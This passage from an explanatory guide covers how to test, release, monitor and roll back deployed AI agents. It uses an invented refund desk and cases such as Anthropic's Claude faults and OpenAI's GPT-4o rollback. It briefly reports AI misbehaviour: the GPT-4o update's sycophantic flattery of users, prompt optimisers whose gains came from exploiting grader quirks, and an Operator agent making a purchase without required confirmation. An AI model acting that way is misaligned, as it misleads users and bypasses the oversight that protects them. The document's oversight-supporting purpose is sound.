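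Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code in early 2026 shows why every case needs this label. Three changes that lowered quality affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. An analyst who can sort complaints by version has a much better chance of separating such causes. Two unrelated experiments also made one of the faults hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get.

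The label has to cover the whole combination, because a part that works well in one version may work badly in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many combinations of agent parts on four tasks and concluded that how the parts combine matters as much as any single part. Instructions tuned for the old model therefore need testing again with the new one.

### A fixed set of cases

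A *regression* is a fall in quality after a change, and a *regression set* is a fixed collection of cases that the agent already handles well. Anthropic recommends keeping this set separate from the harder cases that developers use to improve the agent. The agent should pass nearly 100% of the regression set, so any drop in the pass rate is a warning of a regression. It should pass few of the hard cases at first, and once it reliably passes one, developers can move that case to the regression set.

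Training material from Anthropic suggests running the tests on a schedule and after every change to the agent's instructions, and reviewing any change that lowers the pass rate before it takes effect. After each failure in live use, the team responsible writes a new test case, which stays in the set permanently.

A few failures can be bad luck. If a version has a 99% chance of passing each of 200 cases, it will fail two of them on average. The desk should run the failed cases several more times with both versions before blaming the change. Agents can also vary in whether they finish a task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, 42% of agent-task combinations finished in some runs but not in others.

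A regression set can reveal a decline only in the abilities it tests. One of Anthropic's three changes was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to these instructions.

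### Pairing the results

Suppose the desk in the invented example has 500 stored claims, most of them hard, and runs both versions of the agent on all of them. The old version gets 450 right (90.0%) and the new one gets 464 right (92.8%).

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 442 | 8 |
| **Old version wrong** | 22 | 28 |

The new version fixes 22 claims and breaks 8. The other 470 claims reveal nothing about which version is better, because both versions got them right or both got them wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the 30 remaining claims would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like 30 tosses of a coin. *McNemar's test* measures how far the result is from an even split:

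*z* = (fixes − breaks) / √(fixes + breaks) = (22 − 8) / √30 ≈ 2.6

A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here equally good versions would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. (A more cautious form, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, subtracts 1 from the difference first and gives 2.4.)

An analyst who treated the results as two unrelated samples of 500 would divide the same gain of 2.8 points by a standard error of 1.77 points. That gives a *z* of only about 1.6, which is not significant. Pairing helps because a claim that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

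variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The more the two versions tend to get the same claims right and wrong, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance of the difference. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra testing. To detect an improvement of this size with 80% power, the desk would need about 590 claims handled by both versions, or about 1,570 for each version if they handled different claims.

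McNemar's test can't be calculated from the total scores alone. If the new version had fixed 40 claims and broken 26, the scores would still be 90.0% and 92.8%, but *z* would be only 1.7. For people who have only the totals, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. The rule is based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. For the desk it gives 1.3 points, reasonably close to the true figure of 1.1.

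Someone should also read the 8 broken claims, because a significant gain on the test set can still be a loss in live work. Suppose 400 of the 500 stored claims are hard and 100 are simple, all 22 fixes are hard claims, and all 8 breaks are simple ones. The new version is then 5.5 points better on hard claims and 8 points worse on simple ones. Since 70% of the desk's live claims are simple, the expected change is

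0.30 × 5.5 − 0.70 × 8 ≈ −4 points.

### When cases resemble one another

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. If 12 of the 22 fixes concern the same model of lamp, the new version may have got just one thing right and received credit for it 12 times. To allow for this, the desk can add up the fixes and breaks within each group of similar claims, and square each group's total before summing:

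*z* = 14 / √(12² + 18 × 1²) ≈ 1.1

The result is no longer significant. (It is also rough, because one group dominates.)

Miller found that this correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and grouping the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large. On a mathematics test that asks each question in ten languages, the correction made it 1.9 times as large. An office can reduce the problem by limiting how many stored cases come from any one customer, product or incident.

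### Running each case more than once

The 30 claims on which the versions differed may include some that either version gets right on one run and wrong on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much such variation affects a total score. The study ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is) ten times each on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although nothing was changed between runs.

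Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), and then the wording differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 complete runs of each version, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Both figures are for runs on the same 500 tasks. More runs make the comparison on those tasks more precise, but they don't show whether the result would hold for other tasks.

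For repeated runs of two versions, Miller gives a formula much like the one for a single agent. With *n* cases and *K* runs of each case by each version,

variance of the difference = [ variance between cases + (run-to-run variance of A + run-to-run variance of B) / *K* ] / *n*.

Here the variance between cases is how much the true difference between the versions varies from case to case. New cases are again at least as useful as repeated runs, but someone has to collect them and establish the right answers. Repeating old cases takes only running time if a program can grade them, and it works particularly well when the versions are similar. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and found that run-to-run variation contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of cases. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, pairing reduced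 the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs, unless the agent will also run that way in live use, because it changes the agent being tested. Bjarnason and colleagues' results support this advice. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, where its scores still varied from run to run.

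### Testing many versions on one set

Developers usually try more than one new version. If the invented desk tests ten rewordings that are all exactly as good as the old instructions, the highest-scoring one will typically appear more than a point better by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Comparing every pair without correcting for multiple comparisons produced at least one false "significant" difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

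The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions, which makes 15 pairs. Five of the differences were significant before the correction, and three were still significant after it. At the desk, the gain from 90.0% to 92.8% had about a 1% probability of arising by chance. If that version was the best of ten, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the gain would no longer be significant.

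The problem gets worse when a program proposes changes to an agent and keeps each one that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this with small models and 40 test problems. When no real improvement was available, the program accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest agent ended up 4.9 points worse.

*PACE* replaces the rule "keep it if the score went up" with a kind of bet. The tester starts with 1 unit, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the new version fixes a case, and halves it whenever the new version breaks one. The tester accepts the new version only if the total reaches 20. The desk's 22 fixes and 8 breaks would give 1.5²² × 0.5⁸ ≈ 29, which is enough to accept it. Even if the tester checks the total after every case and stops early, a version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. That limit applies to each version separately,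 so testing 20 versions that are no better could still produce one false acceptance on average.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied automatic improvement on a much larger scale. They created 100 sets of written advice for agents doing command-line tasks and tested each many times to measure its effect reliably. Some of the advice helped, but a selector given one run of each picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. About 62% of the changes it accepted made the agent worse, though that estimate is too uncertain to show that the selector did worse than accepting changes at random. Language models given the full record of each run chose no better.

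Zeng and colleagues then retested the versions that two automatic methods had produced over several rounds. By the methods' own scoring, the versions had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. On retesting, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

Large gains need checking too. In 27 combinations of model and test where the reported gain was more than 3 points, adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

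The desk can protect itself by keeping a second set of claims that it doesn't use to choose a version. It should run only the chosen version and the old one on this set, and replace the claims once they have influenced further changes.

### Holding cost equal

A new version may score higher only because it uses more computation. An agent can attempt a problem several times and keep an answer that passes a check, or choose its most common answer. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites a programming system whose success rate rose from almost zero to over 15% with a thousand tries per problem, and to over 30% with a million.

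"AI Agents That Matter" compared three elaborate agents with a simpler method on the HumanEval programming problems. In the simpler method, GPT-4 wrote a program, which was run on the example tests supplied with the problem. If it failed, GPT-4 tried again, up to five times, at a slightly higher temperature each time. The best of the three agents was not significantly more accurate than this method. Two of them cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times as much. The models are old and the problems easy by today's standards, but the comparison still shows how the benefit of extra attempts can be mistaken for that of a better design.

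A higher price also doesn't guarantee a better result. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the most expensive model was among the best available for its cost on only one of nine tests.

Suppose the desk's old version costs $0.20 per claim and the new one $0.60. A fair test of the new design would also run the old version at $0.60 per claim, for example by having it decide each claim three times and taking the majority. If the old version then does as well as the new one, the new design added nothing. If the new version still does better, the desk has to decide whether the improvement is worth the money. At 10,000 claims a month, the new version costs an extra $4,000, so if it prevents 100 wrong decisions a month, each one costs $40 to prevent.

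One-off costs matter less at this volume. Kapoor and colleagues tuned two agents to give similar accuracy with shorter instructions, which cut the agents' running costs by 53% and 41%. The savings covered the cost of tuning after 1,350 tasks, about four days' work at the desk.

### Shadow mode, staged release and rollback

Stored claims gradually become less like current ones, so a version that passes the earlier tests should next run in shadow mode alongside the old one. People need to check only the claims on which the two versions differ, because the rest cannot show which is better. If the versions differ on 6% of 10,000 claims, people check 600. The comparison must cover everything in the written standard, including steps like the identity check. It won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

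In a *staged release*, the new version then handles a small share of live claims, and the share grows if quality holds. Suppose the new version has a fault that affects one claim in 200. If it handles 5% of the desk's claims, or 500 a month, the fault has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in the first month and will harm two or three customers on average. A full release would harm 50. At 1% of claims, the chance of seeing the fault in a month falls to 39%, so a very small first stage needs more time.

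In a staged release, the new version handles some of the live claims while the old version keeps handling the others. A computer should choose the new version's claims at random, as in a trial with clerks. Because each claim goes to only one version, the results are no longer paired, and detecting a small difference takes thousands of claims. Staged release is therefore better for finding serious faults than for confirming a gain of one point.

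The desk should write its rollback rules before the release, when nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. A single refund to the wrong person might be enough to stop the release. For more common errors, the rule can set a limit on the number. If supervisors normally reverse 1% of decisions within a week, 500 claims should produce about 5 reversals. A rule to return to the old version at 11 reversals would trigger about 1% of the time if the true rate were still 1%, and almost 90% of the time if it had tripled.

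Rollback also requires a working copy of the old version, with its instructions and tools. It does not undo payments the new version has already made, so the desk needs the version labels to find and check those claims. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual releases, with waiting periods, for any change that might make the agent less capable.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

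OpenAI had most of these stages in place in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem.

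The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions in live use, and seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose to go by the positive results rather than the testers' impressions, and released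 the update.

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged the result by similar signs of approval. A model that flatters people can do well on both. An office would make the same mistake if it trained its refund agent to get high customer ratings and then used those ratings to decide whether to release it. Customers may give high ratings to an agent that pays invalid claims.

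OpenAI afterwards said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests of sycophancy to the release process, said it would give more weight to the testers' judgement, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

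Giving more weight to testers could delay useful improvements if testers also have doubts about many good updates and every doubt blocks a release. OpenAI's account does not measure this risk. A reasonable response to a vague concern is to pause the release, collect the conversations that raised the concern, and turn them into a test to run on both versions.

### Who approves a release

Organisations differ on whether a person must approve a change after the tests. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, reported by Plumb, 32% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents already allowed some changes to live systems on automated test results alone, for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards this within a year. Together these groups made up 56% of respondents, down from 75% in July. A further 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future,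 up from 20% in July.

The fall is less certain than it looks. Only about 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of about nine points either way from sampling error alone. The July survey had a separate group of respondents, and both groups were self-selected. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), but this does not explain the fall, because the share also dropped among those buyers, from 88% to 61%.

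Another result suggests the groups differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in a single month, which seems too fast to reflect a real change across companies. In an earlier wave, described by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds allowed or were working towards release without human approval, although only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated tests.

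A firm that automatically approves only low-risk changes still has to decide which changes are low-risk. Anthropic's instruction to write shorter answers made the agent worse at writing code, though it had looked like a minor style change.

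## Monitoring quality over time

An agent that passes every test before release can still get worse in use. The cases it handles may change, and so may the model, the data it looks up, or the people who judge its work. To notice a decline and find its cause, an organisation needs a record of every case, regular reviews of a sample, and a rule for telling a real decline from random variation.

### What to record for each case

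For the claim about the scratched lamp, the invented refund desk could keep this record:

| Record | In the lamp claim | What the desk can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customer's message, photo, order number | Run the case again later |
| Steps | Every search and tool call, in order | See whether the agent checked identity before paying |
| Tool results | The order database returned a price of $60 | Tell a wrong price in the database from a mistake by the agent |
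| Output | Approval, $18, letter | Grade the work |
| Version | 14 | Sort errors by version |
| Escalation | None | Count the cases that the agent did not finish |
| Later outcome | No complaint or reversal after 60 days | Check the grade against what happened |

Commercial tools already collect much of this. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* requires an agent to log the messages it receives and sends, its instructions, its tool definitions and a conversation identifier. Outcomes that arrive weeks later come from other systems, so the desk needs a case number to link them to the log. The agent's steps matter because a final score can hide what went wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the wrong charges and refunds in τ-bench were discovered only through the full transcripts.

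Some signals arrive within minutes, such as failed tool calls, running time and cost. By the end of the day, the desk knows the share of claims the agent approved, the average refund and the number of escalations. Reviewers' verdicts take about a week, and complaints and reversals can take months. The early signals are useful warnings, but they don't measure quality. An agent that starts refusing valid claims produces no error messages. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures, warns that alerts based on technical errors will not detect a silent change in a model. According to the paper, detection usually takes between a day and several weeks.

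Signals that arrive late can also mislead. Suppose supervisors eventually reverse 1% of decisions and make half of those reversals within two weeks. Decisions made two weeks ago will show a reversal rate of 0.5%, which looks like an improvement on last month's 1%. The desk should compare decisions at the same age, for example by counting only reversals made within 14 days of the decision for each week's claims.

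### Four kinds of drift

*Drift* is a change over time that alters measured quality. It can come from the cases, the agent, its tools and data, or the grading standard.

The cases an agent handles can change even if the agent stays the same. Holiday returns would affect the desk's agent just as they affect its clerks. Suppose an agent gets 1% of simple claims and 11% of hard ones wrong. If the share of hard claims rises from 30% to 50%, its overall error rate rises from 4% to 6%.

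The desk can detect this by reporting the two rates separately, or by applying the usual 70/30 mix to each week's rates. Customers are still getting more wrong decisions, so the desk may want to give more of the hard claims to people, but it has no reason to go back to an older version.

The agent can drift because the company that hosts the model changes something without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to detect this. Every hour, they sent a model the letter "x", asked for a one-token reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers used a statistical test to compare averages from different periods. They tracked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) for over four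 months. Six of the ten providers, with 147 of the endpoints, accounted for 36 likely changes. Depending on the provider, that is between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year.

The test can detect a single step of extra training or new hardware, so a change it detects may not affect quality. It costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return the probabilities it needs. Without such a test, a hidden change is hard to tell from chance. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent change in infrastructure, but one failure could equally be normal variation between runs.

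Tools and data drift when, for example, the order database starts returning prices without tax, or the agent keeps reading last year's refund policy. The grading standard drifts when reviewers become stricter or more lenient, or when the model behind an automated grader changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark essays, found that upgrading a grader within the same model family changed scores by up to 13% of the scale. One grader also became unavailable during the study, so the old scores could not be reproduced.

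### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

The desk can tell the four kinds apart by testing the agent on 200 stored claims with known answers. Every week the agent decides each claim twice, once with a frozen copy of its tools and data and once with the live ones (with payments switched off), and a program compares its decisions with the right answers. The original graders also regrade 20 of the agent's old decisions, mixed in with new work, without seeing their earlier verdicts.

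| What drifted | Errors on live claims | Errors on fixed claims, frozen tools | Errors on fixed claims, live tools | Old decisions graded again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | More | Same | Same | Same verdicts |
| Agent | More | More | More | Same verdicts |
| Tools or data | More | Same | More | Same verdicts |
| Grading standard | More | Same | Same | More marked wrong |

Real results will be harder to interpret, because two things can change at once and small changes are hard to see. If the agent's error rate on the fixed claims rises from 4% to 6%, it makes only four more errors in 200 claims. The desk should run the set several times and compare the results claim by claim with those of earlier weeks.

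An unchanged error rate can also hide changes in behaviour. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure for successive versions, which works for successive weeks as well:

drift = cases whose type of outcome changed / all fixed cases

If five approvals become refusals and five refusals become approvals, the approval rate stays the same but the drift is 10 / 200 = 5%. Someone should read those ten claims, because the changes may be improvements. The desk also needs to know how many outcomes change between two runs on the same day, because an agent whose outcomes already vary by 5% between such runs has not drifted. The measure misses a refund that changes from $18 to $24, because the outcome is still an approval. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh cases. A fixed set cannot replace these, because the live claims change over time.

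An automated grader needs the same check as the human graders. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes having the current grader repeatedly rescore a fixed set of work that people have already judged. Because the work and the human verdicts stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring just 20 essays caught four of five shifts. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts contain less information than 20 essay scores. If the grader now reverses 10% of its verdicts, a set of 20 will contain at least one reversal 88% of the time, but if it reverses 2%, the chance falls to 33%. Borderline decisions are the most useful to include because they are the most likely to change.

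### Choosing which cases to review

The best estimate of the live error rate comes from a random sample, in which every claim has the same chance of review. But with a purely random sample, reviewers spend little time on the claims that could do the most harm. The desk can review more of the risky claims as long as it corrects for their overrepresentation when estimating the error rate.

Suppose the agent decides 2,500 claims in a week, 250 of which are refunds of over $200. The desk reviews a random sample of 100 of these refunds and 300 of the other 2,250 claims.

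| | Claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Each reviewed claim stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $200 | 250 | 100 | 13 | 2.5 claims |
| Other | 2,250 | 300 | 9 | 7.5 claims |

Reviewers found 22 errors in 400 claims, or 5.5%, but that figure is too high because large refunds make up a quarter of the sample and only a tenth of the work. The weighted estimate is

(13 × 2.5 + 9 × 7.5) / 2,500 = 100 / 2,500 = 4.0%.

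Its margin of error is about 1.9 points either way, the same as for 400 claims drawn entirely at random, and the desk has checked 100 large refunds instead of about 40. Without the weights, a desk that began checking more large refunds would see its error rate jump and might blame the agent. (Either estimate counts only the errors that reviewers catch.)

Weighting works only if the desk knows each claim's chance of selection. If a supervisor picks claims that look odd, reviewing them may uncover serious faults, but the results can't go into the estimate. Limits in monitoring software can also change the weights needed. Google Cloud's monitors, which typically run every ten minutes, let users set the percentage of traffic to score and a maximum number of cases per run. With a 10% sample and a maximum of 20, a quiet run with 100 cases contributes 10 and a busy one with 1,000 contributes 20.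 Each scored case represents 10 cases in the quiet run and 50 in the busy one, so an unweighted average would understate any fault that appears under heavy load.

### A control chart

The error rate in a sample will go up and down from week to week even if nothing has changed. A *control chart* plots each week's rate between two limits, and a point outside them is a signal to investigate. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual formula, which puts the limits three standard errors from the normal rate *p*. For a desk with a normal error rate of 4% that reviews 400 random claims a week, the upper limit is

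0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 6.9%.

A week with 28 or more errors crosses this limit, compared with an average of 16. If the true rate stays at 4%, that happens by chance about once in 294 weeks, or less than once in five years.

A limit that causes so few false alarms is slow to detect a real rise in errors. If the true error rate rises to 6% and stays there, the desk will find 24 errors in an average week, which is still below the limit. It will find 28 or more in only 23% of weeks, so it will take four to five weeks on average to notice the rise. There is an 8% chance that it will not have noticed after ten weeks.

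The normal rate must come from enough reviews. If the desk estimated it from a single week of 400 claims, the estimate could easily be two points off, and the limits would be wrong from the start. Ten weeks of reviews would reduce the margin of error to about 0.6 points.

Some systems recalculate the limits continually from recent results. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends fixed limits where normal behaviour is stable and moving limits for systems that naturally drift. Moving limits are dangerous for a desk that has promised a certain quality. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it goes from 4% to 9.2% in a year, but limits based on the previous ten weeks rise with it. Each new week is only about half a point above their centre, so the chart may never give a signal.

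### Finding small lasting changes sooner

A control chart looks at each week separately, so it treats four slightly bad weeks in a row as four unremarkable results. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds them up. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025). Each week the desk calculates

new sum = old sum + errors this week − *k*,

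and sets the sum to zero if it comes out negative. The allowance *k* lies between the normal number of errors, *a*, and the number the desk wants to detect, *d*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a textbook on quality control, gives the formula

*k* = (*d* − *a*) / ln(*d* / *a*) = (24 − 16) / ln(24 / 16) ≈ 20.

Suppose the desk investigates when the sum exceeds 10. If it finds 22, 25, 21 and 26 errors in four successive weeks, the sum rises to 2, 7, 8 and then 14, so the desk investigates in the fourth week. The control chart would not have given a signal, because all four counts are below its limit of 28.

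For the invented desk, the two charts take this long on average to give a signal:

| True error rate | Control chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (false alarm) | 294 weeks | 600 weeks |
| 5% | 21 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 6% | 4.4 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| 8% | 1.3 weeks | 1.4 weeks |

The cumulative sum detects small rises sooner and gives half as many false alarms, but it has no advantage for large rises. The textbook suggests using both charts together. It describes a factory test at Motorola in which technicians counted a particular kind of wire break. The cumulative sum signaled at the tenth sample and the ordinary chart at the fourteenth.

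A lower threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. If the desk investigated at 8 instead of 10, it would notice a rise to 6% about half a week sooner, but false alarms would come every 240 weeks instead of every 600. That may be acceptable for one chart, but a desk with 20 charts, for different products and kinds of error, has to allow for false alarms on all of them. Even at the control chart's lower rate of one false alarm every 294 weeks, 20 charts would together produce one about every 15 weeks, and staff who keep investigating and finding nothing wrong will start to ignore the signals.

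After fixing a fault, the desk can start the sum at half the threshold instead of at zero. The chart will then react faster if the repair did not work.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in the systems that run its models lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault, which began on August 5, initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how the company spread traffic between servers increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

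Two more faults followed from changes on August 25 and 26. One change introduced a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The other exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. This fault sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token. An earlier workaround had been hiding the fault, and Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the cause.

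About 30% of people using Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect this many people, because someone who sends 50 messages, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 33% chance of having at least one go to the wrong server. Some people were affected much more than others because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

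Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in traffic.

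The hypothetical claims desk could miss such a fault just as easily. If the fault ruined 0.8% of claims and the agent got the usual 4% of the others wrong, the overall error rate would be about 4.8%, and the control chart would take more than half a year on average to give a signal. Sorting errors by platform, version and hour gives a much better chance of finding a fault that badly affects a few cases.

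Anthropic fixed the routing and reversed the other two changes. It developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it now checks for unexpected characters before each release. It said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use, and it promised better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy.

Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026, this time because of changes to the product. A lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, and an instruction to write short answers lasted four days. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, so a test that starts a new session each time would not find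 it.

That bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which a monitor could have measured. Anthropic believes this is why some users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. A sudden rise in cost per case is therefore worth investigating even when quality scores look normal. The company also lost goodwill because of the late detection. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

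Both episodes suggest that complaints are worth charting separately. The desk could plot complaints per 1,000 claims for each version to show whether a rise is larger than the usual variation. Overpayments would still need their own check.

### Official guidance and current practice

The main American government publication on the subject, from March 2026, is mostly a list of unsolved problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They divide monitoring into six categories:

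- *functionality*: whether the system still works as intended
- *operations*: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- *human factors*: how people and the system interact
- *security*: whether it can resist attacks and misuse
- *compliance*: whether it follows laws and rules
- *large-scale impacts*: its wider effects on people

The methods described above mainly cover functionality. Rao and colleagues' participants reported that this area lacks agreed baselines and thresholds for taking action, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. Rao and colleagues also found that the right answers needed to judge live work are often late, expensive or unavailable. They conclude that best practice is still at an early stage and don't recommend a sample size, an alarm limit or a schedule.

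Software vendors already offer monitoring tools, although there are no agreed standards for them. Google Cloud's monitors score an agent's work automatically every ten minutes and plot the results on a dashboard. The documentation attributes a decline in quality to changes in users' behaviour or in external data, but leaves out changes in the model and in the grader. To detect those, a customer still needs a fixed set of cases and some human verdicts. A decline may also take longer than ten minutes to show up, depending on how many cases the monitor scores and how accurate the scores are.

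The invented desk can choose its review schedule by estimating how many extra wrong decisions would happen before it notices a rise in errors. A rise from 4% to 6% adds 50 wrong decisions a week. With 400 reviews a week and an ordinary control chart, about 220 of these will happen before the desk notices. With 800 reviews, the control limit falls to 6.1% and the average delay to just over two weeks, so the number falls to about 110. The extra 400 reviews take four minutes each, or about 27 hours of staff time every week, whether or not anything goes wrong. That is probably too much for small refunds, and the better first step is to switch to a cumulative-sum chart, which shortens the delay by a week without extra reviews.

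## Cases the agent passes to people

Some claims at the invented refund desk go from the agent to a clerk. These are usually the harder ones, so they affect every comparison between the agent and the clerks. Whoever runs the desk needs to know why each claim went to a clerk, what happened to it afterwards, and whether the agent passed on the right ones.

### Why a case leaves the agent

| Route | Example | What to record | What the clerk needs |
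|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for help | The photo shows a different lamp from the one ordered | The question, and whether the answer changed the decision | The exact question and the evidence so far |
| A fixed rule applies | The refund is over $200 | Which rule | The full claim and the reason for the rule |
| Confidence is low | The agent is 70% sure | The confidence and the threshold | The original documents and the point in doubt |
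| A tool fails | The order database times out | The tool, the error and the steps already completed | A list of what has taken effect, above all payments |
| The customer wants a person | "Let me talk to someone" | When the customer first asked, and when a clerk replied | The conversation, so that the customer need not repeat it |
| A reviewer stops the agent | A supervisor sees a refund going to the wrong account | Who stopped it, when and why | A list of actions to reverse |

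Several reasons for a handover can apply to one claim, so the desk should record which came first. It should also log any decision the agent had already reached, without showing it to the clerk who takes over. The desk can later compare that decision with the right one to see whether the handover was necessary.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fixed rules for irreversible actions, tasks outside the agent's scope and spending above a limit. Software outside the agent should enforce these rules, because an agent can ignore its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues describe a newspaper columnist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought some for $31.43 without the user's confirmation, which it was supposed to get before any purchase. If the desk's payment system rejects any refund over $200 that a clerk hasn't approved, the agent can't skip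 the approval.

### How escalation distorts the comparison

Suppose again that the agent takes over the invented desk's simple claims and the clerks keep the hard ones. These are the results per 1,000 claims:

| | Claims | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before | 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% |
| Agent, now | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| People, now | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Whole desk, now | 1,000 | 51 | 5.1% |

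The agent again seems to beat the old human average, although the desk makes more errors. The clerks' error rate seems to have more than doubled, but they always got 10% of hard claims wrong. If hard claims take longer, the clerks will also seem to have slowed down.

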